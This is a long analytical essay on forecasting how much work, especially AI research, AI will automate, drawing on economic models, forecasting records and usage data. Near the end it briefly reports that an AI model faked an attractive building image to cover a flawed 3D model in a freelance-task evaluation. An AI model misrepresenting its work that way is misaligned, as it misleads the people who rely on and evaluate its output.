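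The paper warns that a different curve could give materially different dates in the tails, the flat stretches near 0% and 100%. Most of the observed tasks had success rates between 44% and 67%, so a forecast of 95% lies far outside the data. As a check, the researchers tried a second formula, the complementary log-log, and got similar projections.

That check is reassuring about the timing but doesn't test the ceiling, because both formulas approach 100% by construction. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 80% also passes exactly through 50% and 65%, but it gives 79% in mid-2029, when the curve with a ceiling of 100% gives 92%. An 80% ceiling could arise because experienced workers disagree about what counts as sufficient. If they would reject one answer in five even from a capable colleague, no AI system of the same quality could score much above 80%. Anthropic notes a similar effect in benchmarks,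 which often level off below 100% because some of the questions are ambiguous or unsolvable.

The projection also assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. Mertens and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound because computing power may become too expensive to expand as fast as before. But the newest models they tested came out in August 2025, so their data don't cover the models behind the rise in Anthropic's index.

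### Success on a task and delegation of the work

A success rate measures what AI can do under test conditions, not the automated share, which is the share of work people hand over to it. Even a success rate of 100% in this study would leave out much of the economy, because the researchers kept only tasks where a language model could plausibly save at least 10% of a worker's time. Those were 11,768 of the 18,786 tasks in the database, or 63%.

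The test conditions were also easier than most work. Each assignment included all the information needed to complete it, so the AI never had to open a file or ask a colleague a question. In a real office, someone may have to find that information first. According to the paper, connecting a model to it can be difficult, expensive or restricted by regulations.

Whether people delegate a task also depends on how long the result takes to check. Suppose AI succeeds at 90% of two kinds of task, each of which takes a person an hour. Nobody can tell in advance which results are bad, so a person checks all of them and redoes the failures. If a check takes 10 minutes, the average human time per task falls from 60 minutes to 16, and people will probably delegate. If a check takes 55 minutes, the average rises to 61 minutes, and they won't. When failures are obvious and do little harm, people may even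 delegate a task at which AI succeeds only 30% of the time.

A high score on general tests doesn't show that a model can do a particular organisation's work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report in which Epoch tried six models on real tasks from its own staff. None of the six met its standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

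### How earlier forecasts turned out

The World Economic Forum's early forecasts of the automated share can now be compared with later results. Its *Future of Jobs Report 2018* surveyed large employers and estimated that machines did 29% of task hours. The employers expected 42% by 2022, and the Forum forecast more than half by 2025. A straight line through 29% in 2018 and 42% in 2022 gives 52% in 2025.

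| Edition | Share of work done by machines at the time | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 29% | 42% by 2022, over half by 2025 |
| 2020 | 33% | 47% by 2025 |
| 2023 | 34% | 42% by 2027 |
| 2025 | 22%, with another 30% done by people and machines together | About a third each for people, machines and the two together by 2030 |

From 2018 to 2023 the reported share rose by 5 points, about a third of the pace forecast in the first edition, even though ChatGPT was released during this period. The 2020 edition lowered the forecast for 2025 to 47%, and the 2023 edition forecast only 42% by 2027.

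Whether the forecast for 2025 failed depends partly on how automated work is defined, because the 2025 edition added a category for work that people and machines do together. The share was 22% counting only work done mainly by machines, far below the forecast, but 52% with the shared work included, as the straight line predicted. The earlier editions split all work between people and machines, so the most comparable figure is probably in between. Counting half of the shared work as automated gives 37%.

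This record is weak evidence against curve-fitting, because the Forum asked employers what they expected and different employers answered each time. It is stronger evidence that people can correctly expect a share to rise and still get the pace wrong by a factor of three.

James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, looked at a longer period in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016). He traced what had happened by 2010 to the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census. Some had disappeared because people stopped wanting the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because a new technology replaced it, as with telegraph operators. He attributed only one disappearance, that of the elevator operator, largely to automation.

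Sixty years of automation therefore took over many tasks but almost never every task in an occupation. Anyone projecting that the automated share of a typical job would reach 100% would have been wrong. However, Bessen counts an occupation as surviving even if machines do nearly all the work and only a few people remain in it. Each machine of that period also tended to do a narrow range of tasks, so workers could move to other tasks. If AI improves on most tasks at once, as Mertens and colleagues found for text-based work, the past rate of one occupation in 270 is a poor guide to the future.

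### No bend so far

People who extrapolate to full automation can point to a good recent record. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that every capability it could measure had so far followed the same curve, and that it had "not yet seen that curve bend". Anthropic included harder-to-measure qualities, such as how good Claude's code is.

The clearest example is the length of software tasks that Claude can complete, measured by how long they take a person. That length grew from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published research results from the original code and data, scores rose from about 20% to nearly the maximum in fifteen months.

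Progress on some measures has even sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its Capabilities Index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024. By October 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives the confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. According to thezvi, METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

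Predictions of a slowdown have done badly over the same period. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, gave a slowdown in 2026–27 as its best guess but allowed that progress might speed up instead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. Critics have also named particular abilities that AI supposedly could not acquire. Anthropic gives three examples of skills that models lacked for a time and then learned: explaining why a joke is funny, working out what other people believe, and solving linguistic riddles. It suggests that models may next learn research taste, the judgment of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing.

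This record is good evidence that AI will keep improving for a while, and a reason to distrust confident claims that some skill is out of reach. It is much weaker evidence that the automated share of work has a ceiling of 100%.

Task length has no upper limit, so it can double from 12 hours to 24 and then to 48. It can grow exponentially for years, but that growth doesn't show where a share will stop. Growth in a share or a success rate eventually has to slow because neither can exceed 100%. For example, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 points in six months to reach 76% in May 2026, a pace that would take it past 100% within three months.

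Growth toward a low ceiling would also show no bend early on. The logistic curve with a 40% ceiling from the fit to Anthropic's index gains 6.7 points from June to July and 6.9 from July to August, before the gain shrinks to 5.7 the next month. In August, growth would still appear to be speeding up, with the ceiling only 14 points away. The absence of a bend can't be strong evidence for a ceiling of either 40% or 100%, because both predict it.

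The measures that have sped up may not be representative, either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration in three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. In those fields, a computer can easily check an answer, and developers have trained their models specifically to improve. A straight line best fitted the fourth measure, which gives a model only five attempts at machine-learning problems and no outside tools. Epoch AI says it has too little early data on this measure to rule out a change of pace.

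METR's estimate for Anthropic has a similar weakness. Diario Popular reports that the underlying index covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement. It also reports that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. The estimate could also understate future progress if automating more research tasks speeds up development further.

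ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, but that the pace of development could increase further by default. Anthropic says that its exponential trends may turn out to be S-curves, and that more computing power and data may not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

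The list of skills that AI has acquired can't show how often ceilings fall, because it contains only the ceilings that fell. A forecaster would need a list of skills drawn up in advance, including those that AI still lacks. Progress on one skill is also a poor guide to progress on the next. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone looking at benchmark scores in 2013 might have predicted how speech recognition would improve by 2015, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. The same example is a reason not to be sure that a ceiling will hold, because in 2013 AI would have seemed to be making no progress on reading comprehension.

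## New tasks, vanishing tasks and tasks that depend on one another

A projection of the automated share also assumes that the list of tasks stays the same, and usually that machines take over each task independently of the others. Neither assumption fits AI research well. Companies produce far more code than they did two years ago, people have taken on new tasks, and some old tasks may disappear. Whether people hand over one task can depend on whether a person or a machine does the next.

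### A rising share without less human work

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By then, Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, the figure for 2026 would be 800, of which people wrote fewer than 160. Human-written code per engineer could still have risen to almost 1.6 times its 2024 level, even as Claude's share rose steeply.

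If output grows by a factor *g* and machines produce a share *s* of it, people produce *g*(1 − *s*) times as much as when they did everything. With eightfold growth, human output falls below its old level only once the machines' share passes 87.5%.

The amount of human-written code is probably below 1.6 times its 2024 level. The lines that Anthropic doesn't credit to Claude include code that other software generated automatically, and the company's method also misses some of Claude's work. Its leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. A 90% share would mean that people write 0.8 times as much code as in 2024, but this estimate is rough because the eightfold growth is for merged code alone. We can't tell from Claude's share whether people at Anthropic are writing more code than in 2024 or less.

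The time people spend on code could also have changed by a very different factor than the number of lines they write, since an engineer may need a day to find the two lines that cause a bug.

The growth in volume extends well beyond one company. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits (saved changes to code) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, a pace of about 14 billion a year.

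Some of the additional work would never have happened without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Staff also use Claude to build exploratory tools and do cleanup they had long put off.

Such projects can raise the automated share a lot. Suppose a team of ten does ten person-years of work a year without AI, then has an agent do an additional job that would take a person four years. If tasks are weighted by the time a person would need, the automated share rises from zero to 29%, even though all ten people do the same work as before.

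However, extra projects can't explain all of the change at Anthropic. Research staff estimated in March that with AI they produced about four times as much on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

The mix of work is changing too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to 20%. The estimated value of the average session, based on what freelancers would charge for similar work, rose by 27%. An automated share measured in October therefore covers a different mix of tasks from one measured in April.

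### New tasks for people

In the model in Restrepo's review of automation, each product requires a fixed quantity of tasks, so machines can only take tasks away from people. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) also allows new tasks to appear. Workers lose the tasks that machines take over (the displacement effect), but they gain work when new technologies create tasks that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect). In the nineteenth century, spinning and weaving machines displaced artisans, while other technologies created jobs for machinists, repairmen and railway conductors.

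The model arranges tasks along a line from *N* − 1 to *N*. Machines do the tasks up to a point *I*, and people do the rest. Automation increases *I*. New tasks increase *N*, and as the line moves up, the oldest tasks drop off the bottom. In the simplest version, workers' share of income is

*N* − *I*,

and because the line always has length 1, the share of tasks that machines do is 1 − (*N* − *I*).

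Suppose machines do 40% of tasks. Over the next ten years, they take over another 10% of tasks from people, new human tasks equal to 10% of the total appear, and the oldest 10%, all done by machines, become obsolete. Machines still do 40%, and their share could stay there for a century even as they keep taking over human tasks. The share rises only while automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, and it reaches 100% only if *I* catches up with *N*.

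Acemoglu and Restrepo then used industry data to estimate both effects in the United States. Labour demand, which they measure as total real wages relative to population, grew by 2.4% a year from 1947 to 1987 and by 1.33% a year after that, with almost no growth since the late 1990s. They attribute the slowdown to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. In terms of the model, the gap between *I* and *N* has been narrowing since about 1987. But the industry data don't record individual tasks, so the economists had to infer these changes, and they treat the pattern only as a hint of faster automation and slower creation of new tasks.

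Job titles give more direct evidence of new work. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite data showing that 70% of American software developers in 2000 held job titles that did not exist in earlier decades. About half of employment growth from 1980 to 2015 was in occupations whose titles or tasks changed significantly. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) tracks new job titles from 1940 onwards and finds that most Americans now work in specialties that have appeared since then. It also finds that new work emerges more slowly in occupations where innovations automate tasks.

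Job titles can exaggerate the change, since an employer can rename a job without altering it. Even so, tracking how many of the tasks that existed in 1940 have since been automated would miss much of the work people do today.

### Whether AI takes the new tasks too

One objection is that AI will do the new tasks as soon as they appear. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model assumes that people have an advantage over machines in the newest tasks. That assumption was reasonable for looms and welding robots, because engineers had to design a machine for each task and could hardly do so before the task existed. A language model is far more general. When people began using Claude Code less for debugging and more for data analysis, nobody had to build a new machine.

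The reply holds only if AI can do a task that few people have done before and that has left little data to learn from. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data makes machines better at the tasks they already do and lets them take over more. Automation in the model ends up partial or full, depending on the conditions. The proof for full automation relies on data from some tasks being useful for others. In the proof, every task eventually benefits from at least a fixed fraction of a stock of data that grows without limit, so machines become ever more productive at all tasks. The proof would not cover new tasks that gained almost nothing from data about older ones.

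AI must also take over new tasks quickly. Suppose new tasks make up 5% of all work each year, and AI takes over each one four years after it appears. Even if AI does everything older than that, people always do the tasks from the last four years, or about 20% of the work. If AI takes only six months, people do 2.5%. But if better AI also creates new tasks faster, so that they make up 40% of the work each year, people do 20% again, even with the six-month delay. This may well happen in AI research, because each new model changes what there is to study.

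The last condition is enough computing power. Fortune (2026) describes an economist's argument that even when AI can replicate every human skill, computing power will be scarce and will go to the work that matters most for growth, leaving less important jobs to people. Suppose an hour of computing earns $20 in drug design, and AI would need the same hour to do a new task that customers will pay $15 for. The computing goes to drug design, and a person willing to do the task for less than $15 gets it, even though AI could do it equally well.

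The evidence so far supports only part of the reply. In Claude Code sessions, Claude makes about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work, but people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do and what counts as done. This suggests that AI can readily carry out many new tasks once somebody has specified them. It is much weaker evidence that AI will take over new tasks that consist of deciding what to do.

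Even where full automation does arrive, the last stretch may be slow. Farboodi and colleagues find that people's share of tasks eventually declines as a power law, which means in proportion to a negative power of time, such as 1/*t*. If the share is 10% in year 10 and falls in proportion to 1/*t*, it reaches 5% in year 20 but doesn't reach 1% until year 100. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the human share halves at regular intervals near the ceiling. If it also fell from 10% to 5% between years 10 and 20, it would reach 1% in about year 43. Data from the first twenty years might not distinguish the two curves, even though they reach 99% automation more than fifty years apart.

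### Tasks that vanish

Tasks can also disappear without being automated. Epoch AI suggests this could happen to the memos that researchers write for their colleagues.

When a task disappears, the automated share rises if people were doing it and falls if machines were, even if AI's capabilities haven't changed. If machines do six tasks out of ten, losing two human tasks raises the share from 60% to 75%, while losing two machine tasks lowers it to 50%.

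People often write memos because they have to pass work to someone else. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) includes the cost of such hand-offs in a model of how companies divide work into jobs. Whoever takes over has to learn what the previous worker did, why, and what state the work is in. In the model, a worker's hourly wage is the sum of the values of all the skills the job requires, so combining two jobs removes the hand-off between them but creates a job with a higher hourly wage.

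Suppose Ana designs experiments and Ben analyses the results. Each task takes four hours and requires skills worth $50 an hour, and Ana spends two more hours writing a memo for Ben. Together they cost $500 for ten hours of work. One person with both sets of skills would earn $100 an hour for eight hours, or $800, so it is cheaper for the company to keep two people, even with the time spent on the memo.

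Then AI takes over most of the analysis, leaving one hour of checking that requires skills worth only $10 an hour. Keeping two people now costs $310, while paying Ana $60 an hour to do both tasks in five hours costs $300. So the company gives her the checking, and the memo disappears although AI never wrote one.

Demirer and colleagues point out that AI can also increase the number of hand-offs. If it makes hand-offs easier or reduces the skills each job needs, companies may divide the work among more people. The model therefore doesn't predict whether memos will become rarer.

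Fixing bugs may also partly vanish as a task, if AI writes code with fewer bugs. The share of Claude Code sessions spent on fixing fell, which is consistent with this but doesn't show that people fix fewer bugs. If the total number of sessions doubled between October and April, there would have been 38 debugging sessions in April for every 33 in October.

Often only part of a task vanishes. An employee quoted by Anthropic says colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help getting a script to run. Claude now provides that help, but the asking, the sense of owing a favour and the awareness of what a colleague was working on have gone. The employee calls each case "a lost bid for human collaboration". If those conversations also spread useful knowledge, the laboratory has lost something that no measure of the automated share includes.

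Vanishing tasks make full automation easier to reach, because AI doesn't have to master work that nobody needs any more. But many of these tasks exist to keep other people informed. As long as a person supervises the research, someone or something has to explain it to that person, so tasks such as writing memos may survive in another form.

### Task chains

Demirer and colleagues mainly study a different kind of dependence. They model work as a sequence of steps and let a company give AI several consecutive ones at once, which they call a chain. A person checks only the result of the last step, so a longer chain requires no extra checking, but the AI is more likely to fail at one of the steps.

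Let *tᴬ* be the time a person needs to instruct the AI and check one attempt, and let *q* be the chance that the attempt succeeds. If the AI tries again until it succeeds, a single step takes the person *tᴬ*/*q* on average. For a chain of steps, the average time is the last step's *tᴬ* divided by the product of every step's *q*.

The table uses numbers from the paper, in minutes, for an invented report.

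| Step | By hand | Instructing and checking AI once | AI's chance of success | Average time with AI on this step alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy figures from old files | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Reconcile figures that conflict | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Draw the chart | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the company decides on each step separately, it gives only the chart to AI, and the whole job takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. When the AI does all three steps as a chain, they all succeed about 26% of the time, so it needs about four attempts. A person takes four minutes to check each attempt, which brings the total to 15.6 minutes. The company therefore gives the AI the reconciling too, even though a person does that step faster and the AI usually gets it wrong.

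The automated share can jump when this happens. The paper counts a step as automated only if nobody checks its result. Before the company forms the chain, no step meets that standard, because a person checks the chart. Afterwards, two of the three steps meet it.

In another of the paper's examples, AI improves smoothly but its use increases in jumps. A company's work has two steps, one much harder for AI than the other, and AI quality runs from 0 to 1. The company uses no AI when quality is below 0.5, uses it only for the easier step from 0.5 to about 0.92, and uses it for both steps above that. The share of steps involving AI stays at 50% while quality almost doubles, then jumps to 100%. A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve just before the second jump would have estimated a ceiling of 50%.

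The order of the steps also matters. Demirer and colleagues consider four steps, two that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, the company does all four by hand, but if the two that AI does well are adjacent, the company chains them and hands over half of the work. Two laboratories that do the same tasks in a different order, with the same AI, could therefore automate very different shares of their work.

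These results depend on the last check catching every error. In real research, a wrong number can produce a plausible chart. If a person had to trace the numbers back to the files and each check took ten minutes instead of four, the chain would take 39 minutes, and the company would do better without it.

Demirer and colleagues also looked for chains in data on real work. They combined the O\*NET list of tasks with Anthropic's records of which tasks people bring to Claude. O\*NET doesn't give the order in which workers do the tasks, so they had a language model put them in order. Runs of AI-executed tasks were 1.45 tasks long on average, longer than when the order was shuffled at random. Among similar tasks, AI was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do one if it also did the task immediately before or after. Whether AI did a task two places away made almost no difference.

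The researchers also found longer runs than chance would produce in a second dataset, in which practitioners had recorded the order of steps in business processes. In that dataset, AI did less of the work when the steps it was suited to were scattered, but the O\*NET data showed no clear effect of scattering. These findings are correlations, and neighbouring tasks may resemble each other in ways the researchers couldn't control for. Chains also appear to be short so far, so the evidence that neighbouring tasks matter is stronger than the evidence that large jumps are coming.

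### Concentrating on the remaining tasks

Dependence between tasks can also keep people doing some of them. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study jobs in which one badly done task spoils the whole result, as the failure of a rubber O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When machines take over some tasks in such a job, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and uses the time to understand what a client wants.

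Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the mathematics. A worker has *h* hours for *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is *a* times the hours spent on it. Output is the product of all the qualities, so at first it is

(*ah*/*n*)ⁿ.

If machines take over *k* tasks and do each with quality *θ*, the worker divides the same hours among the other *n* − *k*, and output becomes

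*θ*ᵏ · (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Suppose a worker has eight hours for four tasks and achieves a quality of 1 on a task by spending two hours on it. A machine achieves a quality of 0.8.

| Tasks the machine does | Worker's hours on each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.33 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2.05 |
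| 4 | – | – | 0.41 |

Output is highest when the machine does two of the four tasks. The worker then does each of the other two with a quality of 2, while the machine would do either with a quality of 0.8. The automated share stops at 50%, although the machine is equally good at all four tasks. The worker still works eight hours, so human working time hasn't fallen.

As the machine improves, the wait before it takes over the next task gets longer. In this example, handing over the third task raises output only if the machine's quality exceeds 1, and handing over the fourth and last only if it exceeds 4, which is four times the worker's quality at the start. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first two tasks would expect full automation much too early.

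The example probably exaggerates the effect, because it assumes that quality doubles whenever the hours double. A researcher who spends eight hours instead of two choosing an experiment is unlikely to choose four times as well. If quality grew with the square root of the hours, the machine would have to be only twice as good as the worker originally was to take over the last task.

It also leaves out costs, which can make the end of the process much more sudden. Imas imagines a company that would have to spend $10 million to automate a task. If its workers have 19 other tasks, the company must keep paying them afterwards, but if this is their only remaining task, automating it saves their entire pay. The company may therefore accept worse results when automating the last task. Gans and Goldfarb likewise find that companies may automate several tasks at once even when machines improve smoothly.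 Workers in such a job could become steadily more valuable for years and then lose that value all at once.

Task chains and O-ring jobs thus lead to opposite predictions for a human task surrounded by automated ones. In a chain, automating the surrounding tasks makes the remaining one more likely to be automated too, because a person doing it by hand has to interrupt the AI's work. In an O-ring job, automating the surrounding tasks gives the person more time for the remaining one, which makes it harder for AI to match the result. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the task benefits from extra human time. Converting a data file to another format doesn't benefit from extra hours of work, but planning an expensive experiment might benefit a great deal.

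## What makes a task hard to delegate

Whether a company hands a task to AI depends on both the task and the tasks around it. Companies tend to start with the tasks AI does best, so the tasks people still do are, on average, harder for AI than those it has already taken over. Automation may therefore be slower in future than it has been so far.

Suppose a laboratory has ten tasks, and AI can take over each one when its ability reaches a certain level: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 12, 17, 23 and 30. If AI's ability starts at zero and rises by one level every three months, it automates the first five tasks in fifteen months but needs more than six additional years for the other five. A forecaster who extended the trend from the first fifteen months in a straight line would expect full automation after two and a half years instead of seven and a half, even though AI improved at a constant pace.

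Automating the easiest tasks first doesn't show how much harder the remaining tasks are. If the last five tasks in the example all required level 6, AI would take them over together three months after the first five. Some tasks may also remain only because AI developers have hardly worked on them. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho expects developers to prioritize coding over writing because coding is worth more. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineers, with median pay of $133,000, but only about 350,000 writing jobs, which pay around $70,000. AI could take over neglected tasks quickly once developers work on them.

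### What scientists bring to Claude

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examines which parts of their work scientists bring to AI. It analyses 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026, 78,135 of them in Claude Code. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), Anthropic sorted the sessions using a list of 7,262 research tasks in 34 disciplines and also surveyed 528 scientists.

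Anthropic then compared the sessions with how scientists spend their working time. The table uses figures from IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026) and leaves out Claude Code.

| Type of work | Share of scientists' time | Share of Claude sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% |
| Data collection | 28.6% | 11.5% |
| Forming ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% |

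The pattern is more extreme in Claude Code, where data analysis makes up 48.1% of sessions, data collection 11.9%, and ideas and hypotheses 2.1%. Use also varies widely by field. People in AI and machine learning are 1.2% of the world's researchers but account for 15.2% of the research sessions in Claude Code.

Anthropic ranked scientists' tasks by how well AI should be able to do them, comparing the tasks in pairs. The top fifth, which includes plotting data and running statistical tests, made up twice as large a share of Claude sessions as of working time, and four times as large a share in Claude Code. Scientists almost never used Claude for the bottom fifth, which includes purifying mixtures and doing field surveys.

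This is what easy-first selection predicts. Importance had much less influence, since the scientists surveyed rated forming ideas and collecting data as the two most important kinds of work. However, Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that the ranking measures theoretical capability rather than how well Claude did when given the task.

### Inability, habit or lack of need

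Scientists may rarely bring a task to AI because AI does it badly, because they are used to doing it themselves, or because they don't need help. The task's share of AI sessions doesn't show which explanation is right, and it can be low even when scientists use AI every time they do the task. Suppose a researcher forms one new hypothesis in a month and discusses it with Claude in one session, then uses Claude in forty more sessions to fix the plots that test it. Forming hypotheses makes up only 2.4% of her sessions, although she used Claude for the only one she formed.

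Lack of need is probably not the main explanation. *The Claude Science product guide* reports that 91% of the researchers Anthropic interviewed wanted more AI in their research, and 79% named trust and reliability as the biggest barrier. The guide promotes a product meant to solve this problem, so its figures deserve some caution. But independent reporting also suggests that reliability is a problem. UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas* says that about 45% of respondents in an OpenAI survey had to spend time checking or correcting the model's answers.

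Habit and product design also seem to affect whether people delegate work on ideas and hypotheses. In Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for researchers, this work makes up 8% of sessions, slightly more than its share of working time. People who choose a specialised tool may differ from other users, so the tool itself may not have caused the difference.

In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, but when scientists explored research directions, they often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. Low use is therefore weak evidence that AI can't help with ideas. It is better evidence that AI can't help with data collection, much of which happens in laboratories or outdoors.

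### Physical presence

A language model produces text, so a person or machine has to fill the test tubes or repair the pump. In Anthropic's ranking, the more hands-on work a task required, the lower AI's estimated capability tended to be, with a correlation of −0.57. In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, described in R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, but only 1% saw it doing so in the wet lab, where scientists handle chemicals and living material.

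Anthropic estimated how much this could limit science in three scenarios. In the first, every researcher adopts current AI. In the second and third, AI takes over 75% and 100% of the work that needs no physical presence. The table shows each field's output as a multiple of its present output.

| Field | Current AI, used by everyone | 75% of non-physical work | All non-physical work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
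| Computer science | 1.96 | about 8 | 15–16 |
| Statistics | 2.02 | about 7 | 15–16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 2–3 | 3–4 |
| Arts | 1.35 | – | 15–16 |

Chemistry and the arts gain little from current AI, for different reasons. Physical work takes up about 40% of researchers' time in chemistry, biomedicine and materials science, compared with about 4% in most disciplines. The arts involve hardly any physical work, but much of the work is interpretation, which current AI does less well. If AI became good at interpretation, the arts would gain as much from it as computer science does, but chemistry would still need people to do the lab work.

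#### From hours to output

Anthropic first estimated the share of researchers' hours that current AI could take over. The questionnaire described five levels of AI involvement, from none to full automation, and Anthropic assumed that these save 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a researcher's time. It assigned each task a level based on its place in the capability ranking. The resulting share was between 27% and 52%, with a median of 38%.

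The next step is cost. Anthropic assumes that a researcher costs $95 an hour and an AI agent $30, and that the agent runs for 0.2 hours to save one human hour, so $6 of AI replaces $95 of human work. If AI takes over a fraction *d* of the hours and the research budget stays the same, the simplest estimate of output, as a multiple of its present level, is

1 / ((1 − *d*) + *d* · 6/95).

For *d* = 27% this gives 1.34, and for *d* = 52%, 1.95, close to Anthropic's figures for the arts and for statistics. For *d* = 100% it gives 95/6, or about 16, which explains the upper limit in the table. This limit depends on the price of AI rather than its ability, so halving the price would double it.

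The simple formula fails for chemistry. If bench work took 40% of the hours and every discovery needed as much of it as now, output could rise to at most 2.5 times its current level, even if AI did everything else instantly. To reach the three to four times that Anthropic estimates, chemists would have to replace some of the bench work, perhaps by using simulations to decide which experiments are worth doing.

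Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) stresses that all these multiples come from a model, not observed gains, and that the model doesn't fully account for equipment and materials or the quality of hypotheses. The 75% scenario also depends on which work AI takes over. If AI took over an equal share of the work in every field, output would rise equally in fields with no physical work, so Anthropic presumably assumes AI takes over the tasks it is best suited to, and computer science has more of those.

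#### Robots in the laboratory

The best reply is that machines can do physical work too. BigHat Biosciences, a drug developer, combined Claude with automated laboratory equipment to improve two antibody fragments. TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs* reports that BigHat's researchers made and tested about 1,010 variants in ten weeks. At Ginkgo Bioworks, scientists can describe an experiment in plain language and have the company's automated laboratory run it.

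General-purpose models are also getting better at controlling robots. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic says in its announcement, quoted by thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that the model can control physical robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained for, such as unscrewing a bottle cap.

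The drug work shows that machines can repeat one kind of experiment many times, and the robot scores suggest that AI may eventually handle more varied work. Neither shows that a robot can set up an unfamiliar experiment in a crowded laboratory. But a robot score more than doubled from one model to the next, which makes it hard to treat the 40% of physical work as a permanent limit.

The need for physical presence is a small obstacle to delegating AI research, because nearly all the experiments run on computers. People still have to install the chips and replace those that fail.

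### Results that are hard to check

Developers train AI models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and receives a reward for attempts that succeed. This works best when success can be recognised quickly, cheaply and reliably. A computer can test a program in seconds, but it can't easily assess the quality of a history book. A task is also harder to supervise when checking the result takes a lot of time or money.

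In Anthropic's study, a task's suitability for reinforcement learning had a correlation of 0.78 with AI's estimated capability, a stronger link than physical work had. But suitability and capability were both ratings, so if the raters assumed that AI is good at tasks whose results can be clearly checked, the correlation partly reflects that assumption.

Checking professional work can be as hard for AI as doing it. The Remote Labor Index team tried replacing its human evaluators with AI judges, but the judges' score for GPT-5.5 was almost three times too high and their score for Opus 4.8 was about two and a half times too high, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while its 3D model remained flawed. A judge has to open the 3D model in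 professional software and inspect it to notice this, which current AI agents do badly.

Human experts who graded a sample of GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, agreed with each other only 71% of the time, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. A developer who trains a model on such grades rewards some poor work and penalises some good work.

Laboratory checks may be reliable but slow. In *Des chercheurs ont utilisé Claude pour cartographier une structure cellulaire en 3D*, Thomas describes how researchers used Claude to map a hollow protein particle. A protocol that Claude proposed delayed the project by two weeks. A programmer who made a comparable mistake might have seen a test fail a minute later.

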